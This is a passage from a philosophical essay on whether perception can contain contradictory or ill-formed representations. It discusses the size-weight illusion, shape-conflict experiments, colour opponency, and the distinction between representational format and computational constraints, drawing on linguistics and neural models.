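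Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, argue that earlier models left out density. In their model, the brain considers three hypotheses: that the two objects are equally dense, that the smaller is denser, or that the larger is denser. For objects that look alike, they gave these hypotheses prior probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent. But if the objects were equally dense, the larger should be much heavier, and the person lifting them feels no such difference. The evidence fits better with the smaller object being denser. Under that hypothesis, the smaller object should also be slightly heavier, so the final estimate shifts in that direction.

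The model closely matched the judgements of thirty people who lifted pairs of equally heavy cubes. Peters and colleagues then told thirty other people that the smaller cube in each pair was denser, and asked them to guess how the weights compared. When these people lifted the cubes a day or two later, those who had expected the smaller cube to be heavier by a larger ratio tended to experience a stronger illusion. The model predicts this correlation, but it could also arise if people who give extreme numbers on one day tend to do so again on another.

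In *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, Bays (2024) offers an explanation based on limited resources. If a sensory system cannot be precise about everything, it should be most precise about what is common. Larger everyday objects tend to be heavier, so the system should be less precise about a small object that is unusually heavy for its size. When someone lifts such an object, the signal from their hand is compatible with a range of weights that extends further towards the heavier, less common ones. If the system takes the average of this range, which minimizes squared error, the object will seem heavier than it is.

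On this account, the illusion is optimal relative to a limited capacity and a particular goal. However, the prior that best fits people's judgements is about nine times as broad, on a logarithmic scale, as the one Bays estimates from measurements of everyday objects. This weakens the claim that the environment's structure explains the illusion.

Researchers had tested both models of the size–weight illusion only on pairs of equal weight. Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025), in *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, asked thirty people to judge 105 pairs of cubes that varied in weight, size and density. Peters and colleagues' model explained only 41 per cent of the variation in people's biases, and for some pairs it predicted a bias in the wrong direction. Bays's model captured the average bias for each cube reasonably well, but not how a cube's apparent weight depended on the other cube in the pair.

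Pisu and colleagues also tried their own Bayesian model. It fitted the average weight ratios almost perfectly but predicted the wrong pattern of variability in people's answers. Their most successful model is a formula that describes how weight and density affect judgements, without explaining why they do. They conclude that the illusion is probably not Bayesian, and note that a complex enough prior can explain any pattern of bias.

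More generally, if researchers can choose any prior after seeing the errors, they can make almost every error count as optimal. A claim of optimality is informative only if something else constrains the prior, such as measurements of the environment or successful predictions about new stimuli. The slow-motion prior does better on this test than the models of weight, because one simple assumption accounts for many different illusions.

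Even if the size–weight illusion is suboptimal as an estimate of weight, it need not be a malfunction. Bays mentions an earlier proposal that connects the illusion with long-distance throwing. If selection favoured the feeling of heaviness because it helped people choose good objects to throw, the feeling might do this well while misrepresenting their weight.

The illusion can also lead people to make a judgement that could not be true. Won, Gross and Firestone (2021), in *“Impossible” Somatosensation and the (Ir)rationality of Perception*, gave people a stack of three identical-looking boxes, one weighing 250 grams and the others 30 grams each. Of thirty people, 90 per cent said the heavy box felt heavier alone than all three boxes did together. The figure was the same in another group, who felt the boxes resting on their open palms, so differences in how hard people lifted cannot explain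 the result.

Won and colleagues argue that no rational updating process should reach this conclusion, because its probability is zero. They also doubt that people were judging density, since a box can easily be denser than a stack that contains it, yet people were astonished by what they felt. But people felt the two weights one after the other, and only the comparison between them was absurd, so the experiment does not establish that they had a single experience with contradictory content.

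### Two tests for an ill-formed state

In *Empirical Explanations of the Laws of Appearance*, Green leaves open whether the visual system ever produces ill-formed representations, but says that they should result from a malfunction and be unable to take part in later processing in the normal way. The experiment with the boxes gives no sign of either. The participants were not known to have any relevant disorder, and they could compare the two weights and report the result. Their representations of weight were therefore probably well-formed.

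A malfunction can produce a well-formed representation, so evidence of a malfunction does not show that a representation is ill-formed. When Buddy Burmester hallucinated purple flowers, his visual system was not performing its function, but the flowers still looked like flowers. Green's argument about the children instead infers from the absence of malfunction that there are no ill-formed representations, which is valid if ill-formed representations always result from malfunctions.

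However, it may be difficult to apply without circular reasoning. Suppose that one function of vision is to produce well-formed representations. Every ill-formed representation would then involve a malfunction by definition, so we could not show that a system was free of malfunction without first showing that its representations were well-formed. The argument about the children would assume its conclusion. To avoid this, Green needs signs of malfunction that do not depend on knowing the format, such as damage, poor performance or abnormal development.

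The test of later use avoids the circularity because researchers can observe what people can do with a representation, but it is not conclusive either. People with pure alexia can see letters and can often write, but brain damage prevents them from reading, sometimes even their own handwriting. On one explanation, the damage disconnects visual areas from language areas. If so, a well-formed representation of a word can go unused in reading because the connection is damaged. An ill-formed representation can also pass the test, as when people understand an ungrammatical sentence.

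The two tests would have nothing to detect if ill-formed states could not occur. Green mentions that the visual system may be physically unable to break some of its rules. For example, representing one place as both red and green might require a group of neurons to be in two incompatible patterns of activity at once. Damage could stop those neurons from working but could not put them into both patterns.

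### Ill-formed by design

Green says that ill-formed states must result from a malfunction. This would be wrong if a healthy system produced such states as a normal part of its work, and ordinary arithmetic seems to provide an example. To add the binary numerals "11" (three) and "01" (one), we can first add each column separately, which gives "12", an ill-formed numeral in binary. Carrying then turns "12" into "100" (four). Many computer chips multiply numbers in a similar way, putting off most of the carrying until the last step.

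Well-formedness is always relative to a system, so one could reasonably treat "12" as a well-formed numeral in a looser notation that allows the digit "2", rather than as an ill-formed binary numeral. But if we do this every time a system seems to break a rule, no system will ever count as producing an ill-formed state. For example, if a visual array had codes for red and green in the same cell, we would just conclude that vision had been using a looser format all along.

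Asking which processes can use the state is more informative. The carrying procedure takes "12" as its normal input, but a procedure designed for finished binary numerals would reject or misread it. Because a state can take part normally in one later process but not in others, the test of later use needs to specify which processes matter.

Vision could work in a similar way. If the codes for red and green can briefly occur together, a cell might hold both while they compete, and pass on only the winner. During that time it would break the rule for finished arrays, although nothing had gone wrong. This is only a possibility, but it shows that a system can have ill-formed states without malfunctioning.

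Green's claim is safer if it covers only the representations that a healthy system passes on for ordinary use. It would then cover the children's conflicting slant estimates if they guide action in the normal way, as Green suggests they may. But if the estimates are inputs to a fusion process that has not yet matured, they may be more like the column totals before carrying, and the absence of malfunction would not show whether the pair is well-formed.

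## Contradictory percepts in adult vision

Children's conflicting slant estimates may come from a fusion process that has not finished developing, but this cannot explain conflicts in healthy adults. In *Empirical Explanations of the Laws of Appearance*, Green argues that adults also sometimes see one object as having two shapes at once, which would violate the Exclusion Law. The argument relies mainly on two experiments. The conflicts in both are small, and no participant saw anything as both round and square.

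### Two shapes for one box

In 2009 the vision scientist Y. Li published an experiment with line drawings of polyhedra (solids with flat faces) that people saw as three-dimensional. In one task, people adjusted an ellipse until it looked like a circle lying on one of the visible faces. In another, they adjusted a parallelogram until it seemed to have the same shape as the face. The shapes Li constructed from the two sets of answers did not match. Green reports that the faces constructed from the parallelogram task were much closer to rectangles than those from the ellipse task.

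The ellipse task measures shape indirectly. A circle looks narrower the more it slants away from the viewer, so the ellipse someone chooses shows how slanted the face looks to them. That slant and the drawn outline together determine the face's shape. Suppose a drawing shows a face as a diamond 8 centimetres wide and 4 high, slanting back around its longer diagonal. Ignoring perspective, a slant of 60° halves the height, so the face would have to be a square. At 50°, its true height would be about 6.2 centimetres and its corners would be about 76° and 104°. Someone who set the ellipse to a slant of 50° but the parallelogram to a square would have given the face two different shapes.

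Green attributes the mismatch to the two codes for shape. The ellipse task plausibly depends on the viewer-centred code, since it concerns how the face is turned. The parallelogram task plausibly depends on the object-centred code, since people have to compare a slanted face with a figure seen head-on. Solid objects normally provide good cues for both codes, so the two agree. A line drawing's cues to distance and slant are too poor to correct the object-centred code's bias toward symmetrical shapes. On this account, an ecological constraint has failed, but each representation could still be well-formed.

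Other work on drawings of boxes fits this account. Attneave and Frost asked people to judge the slant of a box's edges and compared their answers with the slants that would make the box as regular as possible. The judged slants followed these closely but were always somewhat nearer the plane of the page. If people see the faces as rectangular but the edges as less slanted than a regular box requires, a mismatch like Li's would follow.

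*Paradoxical perception of surfaces in the Shepard tabletop illusion* (Tyler, 2011) describes a larger mismatch. In this illusion, two tabletops are identical parallelograms on the page, but one looks long and thin and the other roughly square. Tyler calculates that the tabletops would have to recede at about 45° to account for the difference. Yet the tables seem to have little depth, and Tyler thinks they may look completely flat to many people. This is a promising candidate for a contradictory percept, but it is based on inspecting the figure, without measurements from a group of viewers.

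However, all of these stimuli are pictures, and a picture presents both a flat page and a scene. People might judge the shape of the box in the scene but respond partly to the page when they judge slant and depth. In that case, no single surface would appear to have two shapes. Repeating Li's two tasks with solid objects, viewed with one eye to keep the depth cues poor, would help separate the two explanations.

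### Did people see both shapes at once?

Even if both tasks measure the appearance of the box, people may have seen a different shape during each task. Green compares this objection with the philosopher Tim Bayne's treatment of impossible figures, and replies that we should then expect a noticeable shift, like the one when a tilted square starts to look like a diamond. Green notices no such shift when looking at Li's drawings.

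This reply is weak. It relies on one person's introspection, and the switch from square to diamond is much more striking than a change of a few degrees in a corner. The reply also fits badly with Green's view that people fail to notice small conflicts between the two codes. If people can miss such a conflict when they introspect, they might also miss a small change from one shape to the other, especially when the task changes at the same time.

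Green also considers whether the parallelogram task measures mental rotation instead of perception. People might imagine turning the polyhedron until the face is head-on, and the imagined face might become more rectangular as it turns. Green thinks this is unlikely because the drawing immediately looks like a box with rectangular faces.

*Amodal Volume Completion and the Thin Building Illusion* provides some independent support for this. In its experiment, people looked at a triangular pillar from several positions and drew the shape it seemed to have. The overwhelming majority drew a rectangle, a square or a thin line from every position except the one where they could directly see the two short sides that met at a 45° corner. The pillar still looked rectangular even when people knew it was triangular. A preference for right angles may matter more than the preference for symmetry that Green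 mentions, as *Rectangularity Is Stronger Than Symmetry in Interpreting 2D Pictures as 3D Objects* argues from drawings of box-like solids.

So the bias towards rectangles probably begins in perception, but mental rotation could still add to it. Response times would help to show whether it does, because people usually take longer to mentally rotate something through a larger angle.

A further difficulty, which Green does not discuss, is that vision represents angles only roughly. Suppose one code represents a corner as between 80° and 95°, and the other as between 70° and 85°. People's average settings would then differ by 10°, but a corner of 82° would satisfy both codes. So a difference between average settings does not by itself establish a contradiction. Green calls the evidence "highly suggestive, but not decisive", which seems a little generous given how many other explanations remain.

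### Domes that do not add up

The other experiment used smooth surfaces. Di Luca, Domini and Caudek (2010), in *Inconsistency of perceived 3D shape*, showed people computer images of paraboloids, which look like domes bulging towards the viewer. For a point at a distance r from the centre of the dome, the geometry is:

depth below the tip = C × r² / 2

slope = C × r

curvature = C

The same number, C, determines all three properties. If C doubles, the dome becomes twice as deep, twice as steep at each point and, on the measure Di Luca and colleagues use, twice as curved.

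In the first experiment, ten people used one eye to view surfaces on a screen 2.5 metres away, inside a viewing box, which helped the surfaces look like solid objects. Texture, shading or motion alone defined each surface. The researchers first changed the direction of the light, or how far the moving surface rotated, until the tips looked equally curved, without changing the simulated shapes. People then compared pairs of surfaces for curvature, slant or depth, while the computer adjusted the elongation of one surface until the two matched.

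Surfaces that matched in curvature did not also match in slant and depth. They would have if people had a single estimate of each dome's elongation. The shaded and moving surfaces needed about the same elongation to match the textured surface in curvature (t = 0.05, p = 0.97), but the shaded surface needed a greater elongation than the moving one to match the textured surface in slant (t = 4.90, p = 0.001) or depth (t = 4.33, p = 0.001).

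The problem persisted in a second experiment with richer displays, in which six people, including Di Luca, compared surfaces that had all three cues with surfaces that had one or two. The effect of the cues depended on which property people were judging (χ² = 30.2 with 10 degrees of freedom, p = 0.001).

Di Luca and colleagues explain these results with a model in which vision estimates depth, slant and curvature separately. Each property looks greater when the signals for it stand out more from the noise. The model also predicts how cues combine. Suppose a textured surface looks as deep as a three-cue surface with a depth of 0.9 centimetres, and a moving surface looks as deep as a three-cue surface with a depth of 1.2 centimetres. A surface with both texture and motion should look as deep as a three-cue surface with a depth of √(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5 centimetres.

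Together with differences between individuals, these predictions explained 84 per cent of the variation in people's matches. A rival model based on the surfaces' true elongation explained 17 per cent. The first result is impressive for predictions with no adjustable parameters, but the rival model was a weak comparison. Di Luca and colleagues did not test a model in which people see each surface as having a mistaken but consistent shape.

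Green concludes that vision has separate maps of depth, slant and curvature, each enough to specify a shape, and that these maps can conflict. In one of Green's examples, a shaded dome looks more curved at the tip than a textured one, but less steep near the edge and less deep overall. Its curvature implies that it is longer than the textured dome, while its slant and depth imply that it is shorter.

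But this is a contradiction only if both surfaces look like paraboloids. Suppose the textured surface looks like a paraboloid with a radius of 2 centimetres and C = 1, so that its curvature is 1 at the tip, its slope is 2 at the edge and its depth is 2 centimetres. The shaded surface might look like a cone with a rounded tip. If its curvature is 2 for the first half-centimetre and its sides are then straight, its slope at the edge is 1 and its depth is 1.75 centimetres. This shape is possible, and it is more curved at the tip, less steep at the edge and less deep than the paraboloid.

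The judgements therefore show that people do not see all of these surfaces as paraboloids differing only in elongation, but not that any one surface looks contradictory. To establish that, researchers would have to measure apparent slant at many points from the tip to the edge and check whether the slopes add up to the apparent depth. People also judged only one property on each trial, after an icon indicated which one, so they may have seen the surface slightly differently when attending to its slant than when attending to its depth.

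### Why nobody would notice

If adults sometimes see contradictory shapes, it is strange that nobody noticed before the experiments. Green's explanation is that the two codes describe shape in different terms, so a small conflict is hard to detect without converting one description into the other. A cook could likewise miss a small inconsistency in a recipe that gives the flour in both grams and cups. Each code is internally consistent, perhaps because of its format, and this makes experience as a whole seem consistent.

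People notice no exceptions and then generalize to all experiences of the same kind, as in the dice example. Green groups experiences into kinds by whether people can compare them and whether a series of barely distinguishable steps connects them. Such steps connect the experience of a square with that of a circle, but not with that of red. An experience of something both round and square would involve only familiar shapes, so it would belong to a kind that people think they know well.

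One objection is that this explanation should also apply to vision and touch, which also describe shape in different terms. Yet people are not equally convinced that an object could never look one shape and feel another. Green replies that conflicts between vision and touch are often too large to miss, as with the mug that looks cylindrical but feels flat at the back.

This reply is reasonable and makes the explanation testable. If it is right, people should notice small conflicts between vision and touch much less often than large ones, and they should become less convinced of the Exclusion Law after learning to detect conflicts within vision. Until these predictions are tested, people's failure to notice contradictory shapes is poor evidence against such shapes and no evidence for them.

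### The waterfall and the fork

The best-known candidates for contradictory experience are easy to notice. For example, after someone stares at a waterfall, a stationary rock beside it can seem to drift upwards without going anywhere. The philosopher Tim Crane argued in 1988 that the rock looks both moving and still.

Pautz disagrees. On his account, the rock looks stationary and there seems to be upward movement nearby, but the movement does not seem to belong to the rock, so the experience attributes no incompatible properties to anything. Pautz points out that people also experience movement without a definite moving object in peripheral vision and in the phi phenomenon, an illusion of movement produced by flashing lights. The brain also processes position and movement separately.

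These examples make Pautz's description credible, but they do not prove that it fits the waterfall illusion. People may differ in whether the movement seems to belong to the rock. If Crane is right, the illusion would show that experience can have an impossible content, but separate and well-formed representations of position and motion could still explain the conflict. The illusion would not break the Exclusion Law either, because that law covers only colour and shape. The illusion arises in healthy people after ordinary adaptation, so there is no independent sign of a malfunction.

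Drawings of impossible objects come closer to breaking the law for shape. The prongs of the blivet look straight when Bayne looks at them, but when he looks at the other end, the middle prong seems to lie behind the outer two. He says he never sees all three prongs as having incompatible properties, and that the inconsistency appears only when he tries to put the successive experiences together. Pautz agrees, and Speaks finds the account plausible in many cases.

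Bayne's account fits the blivet because its two ends are far apart and attention can move between them. It is less convincing for a figure compact enough to take in at a glance. The priming experiments leave open whether vision can represent some simple impossible objects as wholes, but priming would not show that anyone consciously sees them that way. Speaks thinks no argument for experiences with impossible contents is clearly compelling, and adds that the difficulty of finding a clear example is some evidence against such experiences.

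### Reddish green and yellowish blue

On the standard theory of colour vision, the visual system compares red with green and yellow with blue. A channel that signals red by becoming more active and green by becoming less active cannot signal both at once. This would explain why people ordinarily see reddish blues, such as purple, but no reddish greens. However, Vincent Billock and Brian Tsou report that people can see reddish greens and yellowish blues under unusual conditions.

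Ned Block uses these colours to argue that a law of appearance can seem necessary and still have exceptions. Pautz accepts that the colours are surprising but denies that they break the Exclusion Law. He argues that a yellowish blue, like purple, is a single mixed colour, not two pure ones. He adds that being wrong about one supposed law does not show that a different law is false.

Pautz is right that these colours are not contradictory, but they may be the clearest example in adults of a broken soft constraint. If Billock and Tsou's observers described their experiences correctly, the opponent channels normally prevent people from seeing reddish green, but vision can represent it when the stimulus is unusual enough. The observers could recognize and describe the colour, so there is no sign that its representation was ill-formed. The restriction would then come from how vision normally produces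 colours, not from the format of colour experience.

### Seeing less after brain damage

Brain damage can cause a malfunction, but its best-known effects on the laws of appearance involve missing contents, not contradictory ones. Bálint's syndrome violates the Perspectival Law if patients see shapes without locations, but not if Craig French is right that they see the location of only one object at a time.

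The patients have difficulty saying whether an object is on the left or the right. This seems to count against French, since it concerns the location of a single object, but there are two other possible explanations. People judge left and right relative to something else, such as their own body or the middle of a screen, so someone who could see only one location at a time might be unable to make the comparison. The patients might also see the location but be unable to use it in a report. Their own descriptions suggest that they see shape without location, but these alternatives make the case uncertain.

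Cerebral achromatopsia may be an exception to Berkeley's Law, which requires, in part, that every visible shape come with some visible difference in quality. Suppose a patient who no longer sees surface colours can still see the outline of a red square on an equally bright green background, although the square and the background look exactly alike to them. This would violate the law unless the outline itself looked like a faint line, which would be a visible difference in quality.

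In both conditions, the remaining representations seem well-formed. Patients with Bálint's syndrome can use shape to identify objects, and patients with achromatopsia can use edges to find forms. Therefore, none of the cases in the table shows both signs that Green expects of an ill-formed representation, namely a malfunction and an inability to take part normally in later processing.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
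|---|---|---|
| Li's polyhedra | Possibly a failed ecological constraint | Two codes may give the faces different angles, but people may have alternated between shapes or partly judged the flat page |
| Domes in the experiments by Di Luca and colleagues | Contradiction not established | Each surface could look like a consistent shape that is not a paraboloid |
| Shepard's tabletops | Possibly a failed ecological constraint | The apparent shapes imply a steep slant but the tables seem to have little depth, though Tyler did not measure this in a group |
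| Waterfall illusion | Probably no contradiction | The movement may not seem to belong to the rock |
| Impossible figures | No contradiction in the blivet, uncertain for compact figures | People may see the conflicting parts one after another |
| Reddish green and yellowish blue | No contradiction, but probably a broken soft constraint | Each is a single mixed colour that vision does not normally produce |
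| Bálint's syndrome | Malfunction without contradiction | Location may be missing from experience, while shape still supports recognition |
| Cerebral achromatopsia | Malfunction without contradiction | Surface colour is missing, while edges still support some perception of form |

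## Is the line between format and computation a real one?

No case in adult vision clearly involves an ill-formed representation. One possible reason is that format rules are just very firm computational constraints. The argument for this is that a feature of a vehicle counts as syntactic only if the system's computations are sensitive to it, so a system's format depends on how it processes its vehicles.

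In *Empirical Explanations of the Laws of Appearance*, Green considers a specific version of this objection. Suppose that whenever codes for red and green occur in the same cell of a visual array, the visual system removes one of them. The two codes would then never stay together, just as the format rule requires, but only because of this kind of conflict resolution, which is one of Green's own examples of a constraint outside the format.

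Green grants that format constraints may be a subset of computational constraints, but still distinguishes them from soft constraints because only breaking a format constraint requires an ill-formed representation. The strength of this reply depends on the notion of ill-formedness it uses.

Firmness cannot replace that notion, since a soft constraint may be so firm that nothing ever breaks it. Green (2023), in *The Perception–Cognition Border*, proposes that each perceptual process can compute over only a fixed range of variables, which may be a constraint of this kind. If a process works out size from distance and the size of the retinal image, no hint or effort will make it use hue. The process that guides visual search apparently cannot use cross-shaped intersections, although the processes that detect transparency do. Hints can change what people see, as when someone who sees a drawing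 as a rat learns that it can also look like a man's face. On Green's account, the hint redirects attention and so changes which processes are active, but not which variables any of them can use.

### Inexpressible, impossible and improbable

A system may fail to represent something for three reasons. Suppose a program reads chess positions from photographs. It records a position in a grid of 64 squares, with room for one symbol in each, and reports the most probable position given the photograph.

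- The grid has no way to record two pieces on one square.
- The grid can record nine white pawns, but the program gives this position a probability of zero, because White starts with eight pawns and can never gain another.
- The grid can also record nine white queens. This is legal, since all eight pawns can become queens, but it almost never happens, so the program gives it a very low probability.

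Strong evidence can overcome a low prior probability. If the program's prior for nine queens is one in a million, it will still report nine queens when a photograph fits them ten million times better than it fits anything else. But no photograph will lead it to report nine pawns, because their prior is zero, and zero multiplied by any number is zero.

In practice it is hard to show that a probability is zero and not just low. An event with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening on each trial still has about a 5 per cent chance of not happening in 3,000 trials. An experimenter who fails to produce a certain percept may also not have found strong enough evidence to elicit it.

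It is even harder to tell nine pawns from two pieces on one square. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a position h after the program has seen the photograph:

probability of h = prior of h × fit of h / sum of (prior × fit) for all positions

Here "fit" means how probable the photograph would be if the position were the true one. A position with a prior of zero adds nothing to the sum, so removing it from the list does not change the probability of any other position. A second program whose grid could not record nine pawns would therefore give the same report as the first for every photograph.

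The difference could show up if something else used the grid. For example, someone might enter nine pawns by hand, and a separate program might draw the board correctly. For vision, the nearest equivalent may be visual imagery. If imagery uses the same arrays as seeing, people might be able to visualize something that vision treats as having zero probability. People cannot visualize a surface as both pure red and pure green. This is some evidence that the arrays cannot express such a surface, but it is weak, because the process that produces mental images may have learned the same expectations as the process that interprets what people see.

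### Grammars whose best outputs break rules

Language is a useful test for the distinction because people can produce ill-formed sentences whenever they like. *Optimality Theory* (Prince and Smolensky, 2002; first circulated in 1993) sets out an influential theory of grammar in which a word or sentence is well-formed if it satisfies a set of constraints better than the alternatives do. These constraints conflict, so even a well-formed word or sentence breaks some of them.

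Kager (1999), in *Conflicts in grammars*, gives the example of the word "bed", which exists in both Dutch and English. Dutch speakers pronounce it "bet", but the "d" sound returns in the plural, which suggests that they store the word with a "d". Here a constraint that forbids voiced consonants such as "d" at the end of a syllable conflicts with one that requires speakers to keep the voicing of the stored word.

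| Pronunciation of stored "bed" | No "d"-like sound at the end of a syllable | Keep the stored voicing |
|---|---|---|
| "bet" | Satisfied | Broken |
| "bed" | Broken | Satisfied |

Dutch ranks the first constraint higher, so "bet" wins, while English ranks the second higher and "bed" wins. The ranking is strict, meaning no number of violations of lower constraints can outweigh a single violation of a higher one.

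The theory also distinguishes what a system cannot express from what it can express but never selects. A generator builds candidate pronunciations from a universal stock of sounds and structures, so anything outside that stock never becomes a candidate. Some candidates lose under every ranking of the constraints. Pronouncing "bed" as "pillow", for example, departs from the stored word without any offsetting benefit. Other candidates, such as "bed" in Dutch, lose only because of how a particular language ranks its constraints.

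This makes it harder to classify constraints one at a time. On Green's definition, the ban on a final "d" is like a format constraint in Dutch, where any output that breaks it is ill-formed, but not in English, where "bed" breaks it and is well-formed. So a constraint's status can depend on which constraints outrank it. Optimality Theory also removes the difference between ill-formed and suboptimal outputs, since an output is ill-formed simply because another candidate is better.

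A visual system could work similarly. If it ranked agreement between two estimates of slant above accuracy about each cue, it would never settle on conflicting estimates, however strong the evidence. The system could build the conflicting pair but would reject it every time, so from the outside it would look as if its format could not represent the conflict.

### Hard rules as very large weights

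Other models of grammar give each constraint a weight instead of a rank. In one common version, each broken constraint adds its weight to a candidate's penalty, and the probability of the candidate is proportional to e raised to the power of minus the penalty. Suppose "bed" breaks a constraint with weight w and "bet" breaks one with weight 1. Then:

probability of "bed" = 1 / (1 + e^(w − 1))

If w is 1, the two pronunciations are equally likely. The probability of "bed" falls to about 12 per cent if w is 3, 0.7 per cent if w is 6 and 0.005 per cent if w is 11. It never reaches zero, but the model approaches an absolute ban as the weight grows. It does not approach a system that cannot build "bed", because "bed" stays on the list of candidates however large the weight is.

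*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) proposes a model of brain circuits in which constraints can become exact. A constraint acts through an inhibitory signal that keeps growing while the circuit violates the constraint. Strong enough evidence can outweigh a fixed penalty, but not one that grows without limit, so the circuit can come to rest only in a state that satisfies the constraint.

In the same model, the circuit also learns rules from how often patterns occur. It learns to suppress patterns it produces during sleep and to stop suppressing patterns it meets while awake. As a result, it produces no pattern more than r times as often as that pattern occurs in the world, where r depends on the learning rates and on how long the circuit spends asleep and awake. If r is 1, the circuit keeps every pattern to its natural frequency. If r is 1,000, it places almost no limit on patterns that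 sometimes occur, but a pattern that never occurs is still forbidden, because 1,000 times zero is zero. The value of r therefore determines whether the circuit has learned something like a set of expectations or a set of prohibitions.

He and Wu trained a network of this kind on 1,000 solved Sudoku puzzles, and it solved all 422,786 puzzles in a test set. While it searches, the network can pass through grids that have the same digit twice in one row, but it cannot settle in one. Competition also keeps it from settling on two digits in a single cell, though this might seem to be a different kind of error because the network's state is supposed to be a choice of one digit for each cell. The units for different digits share inhibition, which lets only one of them dominate at a time. If the inhibition were weak enough, two units could presumably stay active together. This matches the objection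 to Green, which describes a rule of "one symbol per cell" that exists because of how the system resolves conflicts.

### What people's judgements show

If hard constraints differ from soft ones only in weight, breaking a hard constraint should be worse than breaking a soft one but not otherwise different. *Gradience in Linguistic Data* (Sorace and Keller, 2004) reviews experiments that bear on this. In most of them, people rated each sentence's acceptability in proportion to a reference sentence, so one that seemed three times as acceptable got three times the number.

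In one experiment, Keller tested variations on "Which friend has Thomas painted a picture of?" Some broke constraints that Sorace and Keller class as soft, such as "Which friend has Thomas painted the picture of?" Others broke hard constraints, such as "Which friend have Thomas painted a picture of?" People found the sentences that broke hard constraints significantly less acceptable. But sentences of both kinds became less acceptable with each further violation, so even hard violations came in degrees.

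Hard violations could also add up. People found "Which friend has Thomas painted a picture of her?" worse than a sentence with only the wrong word order or only the wrong verb form, but just as bad as a sentence with both errors. A model with weights would predict this result. It is evidence against strict ranking, under which two lesser violations can never equal a greater one.

The effects of context are harder to explain with weights alone. In another experiment, Keller studied sentences that leave out repeated words. "John believes Mary to be guilty, and Tom to be innocent" normally means that John believes Tom to be innocent. It could also mean that Tom believes Mary to be innocent, but that reading connects "Tom" with the more distant "John", which one constraint discourages. A different constraint prevents "John persuaded Dr. Thomas to examine Jane and Bill Martha" from meaning that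 Bill persuaded Dr. Thomas to examine Martha.

In an unhelpful context, breaking either constraint was about equally bad. When the context supplied the missing words, breaking the first constraint no longer made a significant difference, but breaking the second was as bad as before. If the constraints differed only by a fixed weight, violations that were equally bad in one context should have been equally bad in the other. Sorace and Keller therefore classify constraints by a group of properties, including the effects of context and how people learn and lose a language. For example, Italians with long exposure to English may use subject pronouns where Italian would normally omit them, but they do not start omitting pronouns where Italian requires them.

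A similar test in vision would add cues that badly aligned contour fragments belong together and check whether the visual system then groups them. Even if it never did, the constraint could still be computational, because a computation could assign that grouping zero probability. The test can therefore separate firm constraints from flexible ones, but it can't show that a firm constraint is a format constraint.

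Graded judgements do not prove that well-formedness comes in degrees. Ungerer (2023), a review of Elaine Francis's book on the subject, notes that some researchers keep a strict grammar and attribute the gradation to other factors in language use, while others put constraints of different strengths into the grammar itself. Acceptability and grammaticality also appear to differ slightly. *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)* (Juzek, 2025) found that judgements of the two agree in about 83 per cent of cases, and that intermediate cases are common.

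### Understanding ungrammatical sentences

Anyone who reads "Which friend have Thomas painted a picture of?" can understand the question, so Green's test of normal later use is not conclusive. One response is to also look at how easily people process a sentence. In sentence-matching experiments, people see two sentences one after the other and decide as quickly as possible whether they are identical. Sorace and Keller report that agreement errors, like "have Thomas", slowed people down, but some violations of softer constraints did not. This fits the idea that ill-formed sentences disrupt normal processing even when people understand them. However, other researchers have suggested that people were slower because they were correcting the errors.

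If the ill-formed item in the example is a sentence on the page, the example is less of a problem for Green, because the reader's mind might turn the sentence into a well-formed representation before working out its meaning. For the test of later use to fail in the same way inside the visual system, one part of that system would have to repair the ill-formed outputs of another. This is possible, but people's ability to interpret bad grammar does not show that it happens.

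### Format without public symbols

Philosophers often explain format with sentences, numerals and maps, as Green does. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani warn in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* that these comparisons can mislead. People use public symbols to communicate, and conventions help fix the symbols' meanings. Inside a brain, other parts of the brain respond to a representation mechanically, rather than interpreting it as a reader would.

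The paper illustrates the danger with a debate about neural networks. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought must have a language-like format, because people who can think one thing can also think many related things. Most networks lack such a format, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that these networks could not explain how people think. But later work suggests that networks can come close to this ability through a complex system of soft constraints. An ability that seems to require rules of syntax may therefore have a different source.

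In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo define format without relying on public symbols. They say a system's format consists of two kinds of constraint on its vehicles. Inner constraints limit the values each vehicle can take, and outer constraints are the limits vehicles place on one another's values. They compare this to an action figure. The range of positions its arm can take is like an inner constraint, and it is like an outer constraint if moving one leg also moves the other.

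Their main example is place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. These cells are not arranged in the brain the way the locations are arranged in space, although people often describe them as forming a map. The format depends on which cells tend to be active together. If one fires at a high rate, certain others will probably fire too. The outer constraints are therefore probabilistic, yet Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo count them as part of the format.

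Green draws the line differently. For Green, a strong expectation that two slant estimates will agree lies outside the format, but on the computational account it could be an outer constraint and so belong to the format. The two accounts use "format" for different purposes. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo want it to explain which operations a system can perform and how efficiently, and probable connections matter as much to that as absolute ones. Green wants it to explain why certain contents never occur, so the important question is which combinations are ruled out altogether.

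Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo also accept that formats have fuzzy boundaries. An investigator may group two slightly different systems of place cells together to explain how animals find their way, but separate them to explain a small difference in performance.

Even so, some inner constraints are sharp. In a digital computer, voltages vary continuously, but later circuits respond only to voltages in two ranges, one for 0 and the other for 1. A voltage between the ranges has no value for those circuits, so it is clearly ill-formed rather than an unlikely 0 or 1. This does not depend on any convention about symbols.

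### Can behaviour reveal the difference?

The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone cannot reveal how a mind structures its representations. An experimenter observes only what people respond to, how they respond and how long they take. To predict this behaviour, a theory of representations must be combined with a theory of the processes that use them, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. For example, one program might store the time as hours and minutes, and another as the number of minutes since midnight. With the right conversions, both could answer every question correctly, and adding a short delay to the faster program could make their response times match.

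Lande replies that Anderson's argument overlooks evidence about which mental states can occur together or vary separately. In one kind of experiment, people sort rectangles by shape while the colours either stay the same or vary at random. If varying the colours does not make people slower or less accurate, shape and colour probably have separate representations, because any disturbance in a single shared representation would affect both. Lande argues that this conclusion does not depend on a detailed theory of how people sort rectangles. Someone could invent a process that explains the results without separate representations, but psychologists rarely have to choose between theories that differ only in such inventions.

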